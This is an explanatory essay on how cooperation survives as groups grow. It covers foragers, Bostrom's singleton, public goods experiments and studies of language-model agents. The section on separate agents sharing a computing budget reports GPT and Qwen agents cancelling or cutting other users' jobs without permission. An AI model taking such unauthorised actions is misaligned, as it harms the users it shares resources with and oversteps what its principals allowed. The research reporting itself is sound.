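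One reason is that a body grows from a single fertilised egg, so its cells are nearly identical genetically and selection among them has little variation to act on. Bodies also suppress the cheaters that mutation produces. Damaged cells often stop dividing or destroy themselves, and the immune system kills many of those that don't. A cancer that escapes these controls usually dies with its host and doesn't spread to other bodies the way a successful free-rider can spread through a population.

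Elephants have far more cells than humans but don't get proportionally more cancer, and they have extra copies of a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die. Selection between bodies can therefore produce stronger controls on cells as bodies get larger. Human societies can imitate these controls, but their members aren't genetically identical and can leave descendants of their own, so they have much more reason to compete with one another than cells in a body do.

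### Cooperation among foragers

Many researchers think that human cooperation evolved in bands of 20 or 30 people, where kinship and reciprocity could sustain it, and that it persists in modern societies because our psychology hasn't adapted to larger groups. Boyd and Richerson argue against this "mismatch hypothesis" in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, which collects evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers often cooperated in groups much larger than these bands.

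| Activity | People involved |
|---|---|
| Caribou hunt near the Coppermine River in Canada, 1771 | 350–600 |
| Bison hunt in Colorado about 8,500 years ago | About 150 |
| Yurok salmon weir across the Klamath River in California | Several hundred to cut timber, about 70 to build |
| Eel harvests in south-eastern Australia | 800–1,000 at the best sites |
| Iñupiaq raid on a village of about 600 in Alaska, early 19th century | 350–400 |

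Some of these numbers are rough. For example, archaeologists estimated the size of the bison hunt from the amount of meat the hunters butchered. Boyd and Richerson also admit that they deliberately looked for cases of large-scale cooperation, so their examples show that such cooperation was possible without a state, but not how common it was.

Also, not every large gathering created a strong temptation to free-ride. In the Congo Basin, where more than 60 people sometimes hunted together, whoever owned a net kept the animals it caught. A battle is a better test of large-scale cooperation, because a fighter who hangs back is much safer and barely changes the outcome.

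Boyd and Richerson think that people, and perhaps earlier human species, have hunted together in large numbers for several hundred thousand years. If this had harmed those who took part, selection would have had plenty of time to make people less willing to do it. In Africa, where modern humans evolved, only a few sites from the relevant period preserve enough animal bones to show how people hunted, and two of them suggest communal hunts.

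Large-scale cooperation among foragers is not in itself evidence that competition between groups produced it. However, large conflicts were more common between groups with different languages or tribal identities than within them, which fits that explanation. The Modoc of northern California and Oregon, for instance, often raided their neighbours but never other Modoc villages.

Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2021), in *Cooperation in large-scale human societies*, argue instead that people are largely self-interested and kept cooperating because they devised new rules as their societies grew. Glowacki and Lew-Levy (2022), in *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation*, credit several mechanisms that need no central authority, including social norms, reciprocal exchange, reputation and risk-sharing arrangements.

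These explanations overlap. People might adopt a rule because it benefits them, and the rule might then spread because groups that have it grow faster, as happened in Powers and Lehmann's simulations of institutions. The disagreement is about whether people contribute even when it leaves them worse off after counting penalties and rewards. If they do, selection between groups would explain more of their cooperation. Counting the people who join a hunt or a battle doesn't show whether joining left them worse off.

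### When no rival group is left

Iñupiaq raiders each risked their lives for their own side, and they aimed to kill everyone in the village they attacked. Cooperation within a group can help it harm other groups. It can also waste resources on both sides. If two valleys each spend a fifth of their harvest on weapons, neither gains an advantage and both have less to eat.

A group that includes everyone has no rivals, so competition between groups can't help it cooperate. If the 200 people in the earlier example formed a single group, the share of cooperators would fall from 50% to 47.9% in one generation instead of rising to 51.7%. If humanity fails to protect the climate, no other humanity can take its place. People may still bring cooperative habits from smaller groups, but habits that evolved through war could include hostility to outsiders.

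Rival groups can restrain one another without a higher authority. Boyd and Richerson describe a legal system shared by the Yurok, Hupa and Karok of northern California, in which every injury or insult had a price. The offender and the victim negotiated payment with a mediator's help, and no chief could force them to agree. Among the nearby Nomlaki, older men went with war parties and urged them to settle. Each death raised the compensation that the warriors would owe, so fighting usually stopped after one or a few casualties.

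These people lived near one another and wanted to trade, which gave them good reasons to keep the peace. Such reasons are much weaker between strangers, or when one side could destroy the other in a single attack.

### A single authority over all competitors

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a more drastic remedy, the singleton, which he defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code that everyone follows, if people could detect and punish violations and treated those who followed the code better than those who didn't.

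A singleton could prevent arms races, stop Hanson's settlers from using up resources in a race to colonise space, and change which behaviours help people to survive and reproduce. It would need power over every competitor within reach, so a government that ruled only Earth wouldn't qualify if independent colonies existed elsewhere. Alexander hopes that a superintelligent AI with human values could fill this role, since he thinks any place that people shield from competition will eventually lose to competitors outside.

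The main danger is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation. When one state has a terrible government, its people may flee, other states may overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. None of this can happen if there are no other states. Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanent. An attempt to establish one by force could also start the kind of war it was meant to prevent.

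A single ruler doesn't end competition either. Even a dictator depends on generals and officials, who compete for influence and may try to replace him. Competition between states gives rulers some reason to keep their country productive, whereas a ruler of the whole world would face only internal rivals.

Bostrom nonetheless thinks a singleton will probably form. He notes that human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and that extending this trend leads to a single world order. The trend is weak evidence about how well such an order would work, because many of those larger societies grew strong by competing with others of their kind.

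Assadi considers two alternatives to a world government. States might coordinate well enough to ban practices that nobody wants but that competition would otherwise force on them. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals. If avoiding an evolutionary future requires at least one of these three conditions, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that all three fail. For example, if a world government has an even chance of forming, coordination has an even chance of succeeding without one, and defence has an even chance of being strong enough if both of those fail, then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least one in eight.

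Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain different societies within itself, so that people could learn from one another's successes and mistakes. It would have to let those societies compete enough to expose bad ideas, but stop them from sacrificing everything else to win.

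## What people and AI agents do as groups grow

Theory predicts that selfish players who know which round is the last will never contribute to a public good, whether there are four of them or a thousand. In laboratory experiments, however, people typically give 30–50% of their money in the first round of a ten-round game and less as the game goes on. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment followed this pattern when they couldn't punish one another.

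Researchers disagree about why contributions decline. Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter think many people are willing to contribute as long as others do, and cut back when they find that others are giving less. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West (2021) analysed 237 public goods games and favour the explanation that people start out unsure or mistaken about how the game works and learn from experience how to earn more. If Fischbacher and Gächter are right, people may keep contributing when they are confident that others will, as in an Assurance game. If people are instead learning that contributing loses them money, cooperation will decline with experience however well a group starts.

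### Group size and the per-capita return

In both theory and experiments, the effect of group size depends on what stays fixed as the group grows. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten at per-capita returns of 0.3 and 0.75. Group size had no clear effect when the per-capita return stayed the same, but larger groups contributed less if the return fell as they grew. For example, groups of four with a return of 0.75 and groups of ten with a return of 0.3 both have r = 3, but the groups of ten free-rode more.

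In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (1994), Isaac, Walker and Williams extended this to groups of 40 and 100. Most of the players were students who logged in every few days and earned extra course credit instead of cash. With a per-capita return of 0.3, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than the groups of four and ten. With a return of 0.75, size made no visible difference.

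In the groups of 100, between 35% and 40% of players gave nothing in the last round. But the software recorded anyone who didn't log in as giving nothing. About as many people didn't log in during the later rounds, so many of the apparent free-riders may have been absent.

Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, also found that groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the per-capita return was low. But Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, found that medium-sized groups cooperate more than small or large ones when a public good's benefits level off after enough people have contributed.

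### Testing Olson's claim

Olson expected large groups to provide almost nothing when each contributor gets almost nothing back. *Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) tested this by connecting laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play together. Each person had €1.20 in each of ten rounds. The table shows the share of this money they contributed.

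| Group size | Per-capita return | r | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 39% | 8% | 23% |

Weimann and colleagues seem too generous to large groups when they conclude that Olson was wrong. They reason that even groups of 100 contributed, and that those with a per-capita return of 0.04 gave about as much as groups of eight. But one comparison supports Olson's claim that larger groups fall further short of the best outcome. Groups of eight and groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 both had r = 2, and the larger groups contributed half as much overall and less than a third as much in the last round. When the per-capita return stayed the same, however, groups of 100 contributed slightly more than groups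 of 60.

Weimann and colleagues suggest that people contribute more when it is more obvious that everybody gains from cooperation. They measure this by the average member's net gain when somebody contributes one unit, which is the per-capita return minus 1/n, or (r − 1)/n. Further experiments with groups of 20 to 60 supported the idea. With r = 2, the net gain is 0.125 for a group of eight, 0.01 for a group of 100 and 0.001 for a group of a thousand, so we might expect contributions to keep falling as such groups grow.

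### A thousand players

*Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) compared a group of 1,000 people with a group of 100. Each person received ten points a day for two weeks and decided online how many to contribute. Both groups had r = 10, so the per-capita return was 0.1 in the smaller group and 0.01 in the larger one.

Average contributions in the two groups were indistinguishable. People gave a little under half their points on the first day and slightly more over the next two or three days. Contributions then declined, though more slowly than in most small groups.

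This result is hard to reconcile with Weimann and colleagues' measure, which is a tenth as large for the group of 1,000 as for the group of 100. Perhaps people respond to the gain from full cooperation, which was tenfold in both groups and much larger than in the German experiments. The experiment had only one group of 1,000, so we can't tell how much such groups vary. It suggests that contributions needn't collapse just because a group is very large, but they were still falling when the experiment ended.

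The information people received mattered more than group size. In some other groups of 100, players saw how many people had given each amount but not the average. By the sixth day, most gave either everything or nothing. Players who saw only the average, as members of large groups often do, mostly gave amounts in between.

### When nobody knows which round is the last

All these games had a known last round, so the folk theorem doesn't apply to them. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) studied games that ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. Groups of two, three, four, six and nine people played a prisoner's dilemma in which they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. In one version, each cooperator gave up 4 points and added 8 to the others' total, whatever the size of the group.

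The researchers chose the payoffs so that "never again" required the same patience in every group. The lowest δ that could sustain cooperation was one half or two-thirds, depending on the version. The actual δ was far higher, so cooperation was an equilibrium at every group size.

People nevertheless cooperated 57% of the time in pairs but only 13% of the time in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three cooperated more as they gained experience, but larger groups didn't. Groups of four or more hardly ever had every member cooperating at once.

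Martínez-Martínez and Normann think doubt about the other players explains this. Suppose a player believes that each of the others will follow "never again" with probability p and will otherwise always defect. In the version above, she should cooperate only if

pⁿ⁻¹ ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

This resembles the earlier condition for strict reciprocators to do better than defectors, but uses a player's belief instead of the share of reciprocators in the population. The table gives the lowest p at which she should cooperate. The last two rows extend the formula to groups much larger than those in the experiment.

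| Group size | Lowest p |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 9 | 45% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% |

The formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. People in pairs defected more than 40% of the time, even though very little trust was enough to justify cooperating. The formula also treats every tenth of a second as a round, which is faster than anyone can react, so the true thresholds are higher. Still, the experiment separates the difficulty of sustaining cooperation from the need to trust more people, two problems that usually occur together. Large groups cooperated less even when cooperation was just as easy to sustain as in small ones, apparently because of the extra trust required.

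Another 70 or so people played a version with a slider that let them cooperate partially. They cooperated much less, though we might expect partial cooperation to help a group build trust gradually.

### Language models as players

Researchers can test hundreds of AI agents far more cheaply than hundreds of people, but a language model's choices are harder to interpret. A model doesn't receive the money or course credit that motivates students in these experiments. Its training data also probably included many papers about these games, so it may repeat a familiar answer instead of working out which choice is best.

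Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether models respond to what is at stake. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of a 120-unit target, there is a known risk that everyone loses what they have kept. Reaching the target takes an average of 20 units from each player, so it is worthwhile for the group only if the risk is above 50%. In an earlier experiment with people, half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

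Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, although this lost them units and helped nobody. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which plan would earn more units, several models answered correctly but kept contributing the same amount.

The next table shows how much each model contributed at zero risk, before and after the researchers added a statement that only its own payoff mattered.

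| Model | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The statement led three models that had seemed generous to give little or nothing, so results from a single prompt are weak evidence of how cooperative a model is. But it didn't make most of them weigh the risk. Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing their savings.

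Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, usually with each player contributing exactly 2 units per round. When a Qwen player replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Any group of agents that aims for exactly the amount it needs can fail if one member does this, and a larger group is more likely to include such a member. But Qwen's habit of stopping in the last round is specific to that model and these prompts.

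Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if users copied those that earned more. When the population was a single group of six, the model that contributed least did best. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. Stewart and Plotkin similarly found that cooperation is hardest to sustain when the whole population plays as a single group.

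### Hundreds of agents

To study larger groups, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in advance and turn them into code. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies when told to look after the group and 512 when told to act selfishly. The strategies could respond to how many players had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not to particular players.

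The researchers then simulated 512 users, who tended to copy the model and instructions of users with higher payoffs. They played three games of 20 rounds each: a public goods game with r = 2, a game in which at least half the group must contribute to avoid a disaster, and a game in which players harvest a shared resource. The table shows where the populations ended up. A group payoff of 0% is the worst total the players could have received, and 100% is the best.

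| Game | Group payoff, 4 players | Group payoff, 64 players | Users with cooperative instructions, 4 players | Users with cooperative instructions, 64 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The theory already predicts much of this for the public goods game, because r stays fixed at 2 and retaliation works badly in large groups. If users copy whoever earns more, selfish instructions should spread no matter which company's model carries them out. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in groups of four to selection between groups, though reciprocity may also have helped.

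The models did differ when there was no copying. In the public goods game, groups using only Gemini's selfish strategies still did fairly well, because those strategies often cooperated until the last round, while groups using only GPT's selfish strategies got almost the lowest possible payoff. But Gemini was the weakest model in large groups that shared a resource. Even when all 64 players used its cooperative strategies, they achieved only about half of the possible gains.

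These tests also included groups of 256. In the game about avoiding a disaster, all three models produced the same pattern: groups with a selfish majority did worse the larger they were. Because each strategy was fixed in advance and agents couldn't communicate, the study is weak evidence of what they would do if they could negotiate or keep records of one another's behaviour.

### Longer memories and more reasoning

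Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that a longer memory often makes cooperation harder to sustain among language models. In theory it shouldn't, because a player can always ignore what happened long ago. Two or three copies of a model played up to 500 rounds of a game and could see between 0 and 80 previous rounds. The researchers told the models that another round was 99% likely and instructed them to maximise their long-term payoffs.

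Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four games. In a public goods game, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 75% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 4% when it could see 80. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in almost every round in both cases.

The content of the history seems to matter more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced most of an 80-round history in one of the games with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, the models cooperated much more. An occasional defection provokes retaliation, and an 80-round history keeps both in the model's input long afterward.

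Written-out reasoning often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B with an 80-round history cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly, but only 7% of the time when it first wrote out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues picked out the game in which each model did worst, so these figures exaggerate the typical effect. They also cite two 2025 studies, by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and by Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado, which found that models built to reason at length can cooperate less than other models.

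This is some evidence that more reasoning leads to more free-riding, but it doesn't show that intelligence itself does. In a public goods game with a known last round, a selfish player who reasons well should free-ride. In Liu and colleagues' games, there was nearly always another round to come, so careful reasoning could equally have favoured cooperation.

What a model reasons about also matters. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. With an 80-round history, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%, and it also cooperated much more in the other three games. Since 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, the model may partly have learned to cooperate by default. Either way, training can change how much a model cooperates, so we shouldn't expect all intelligent agents to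 behave the same way.

### One agent for each user

Abstract games leave out most of what AI agents do at work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested more realistic tasks in which several users' requests competed for a shared resource. It compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone.

In one task, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the work completed, as a percentage of the best possible result.

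| Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that can't talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. For GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole decline. An agent that never acts gets nothing done for its own user either, so this isn't ordinary free-riding.

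Other agents took more than their share. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per session, while Opus 5 agents never did. Sessions with this interference usually completed more valuable work than other sessions of the same scenario.

Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved results for teams of every size. When the researchers told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users did better than the single agent, but teams with 16 didn't. The leader's role is much like that of Hume's magistrates.

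Better instructions can also improve a team's results without a leader. In another task, 17 to 52 agents tried to book urgent appointments at a full clinic. Clearer rules about when and how to book raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent without those rules. Much of what went wrong in these teams was therefore poor coordination, which agents can often fix without giving up anything for the group.

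### When agents all make the same choice

Agents that reason alike may find it easier to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, as Hofstadter hoped, but their similarity hinders them when they need to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent in a group one job and a choice of two servers. In one test, nine jobs remained in the last round. The first server had just recovered from a failure and could handle six of them, while the second could handle two.

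The agents learned that the first server was working again, and 24 groups of nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents also knew that the recovery would last. In all 24 groups, every agent then chose the first server. Each group completed six jobs, when it could have completed eight by also using the second server. Any one agent could have raised its chance of success from two-thirds to certainty by switching to the second server.

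Each agent could have helped both itself and the group by choosing differently, so this wasn't free-riding. Any agents that process the same information in the same way can fail in this way unless they randomise. If each of the nine had independently picked the second server with probability 2/9, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused. The researchers then gave each agent a number without explaining its purpose. Groups of GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread out more and completed more jobs when their numbers differed than when they were all the same.
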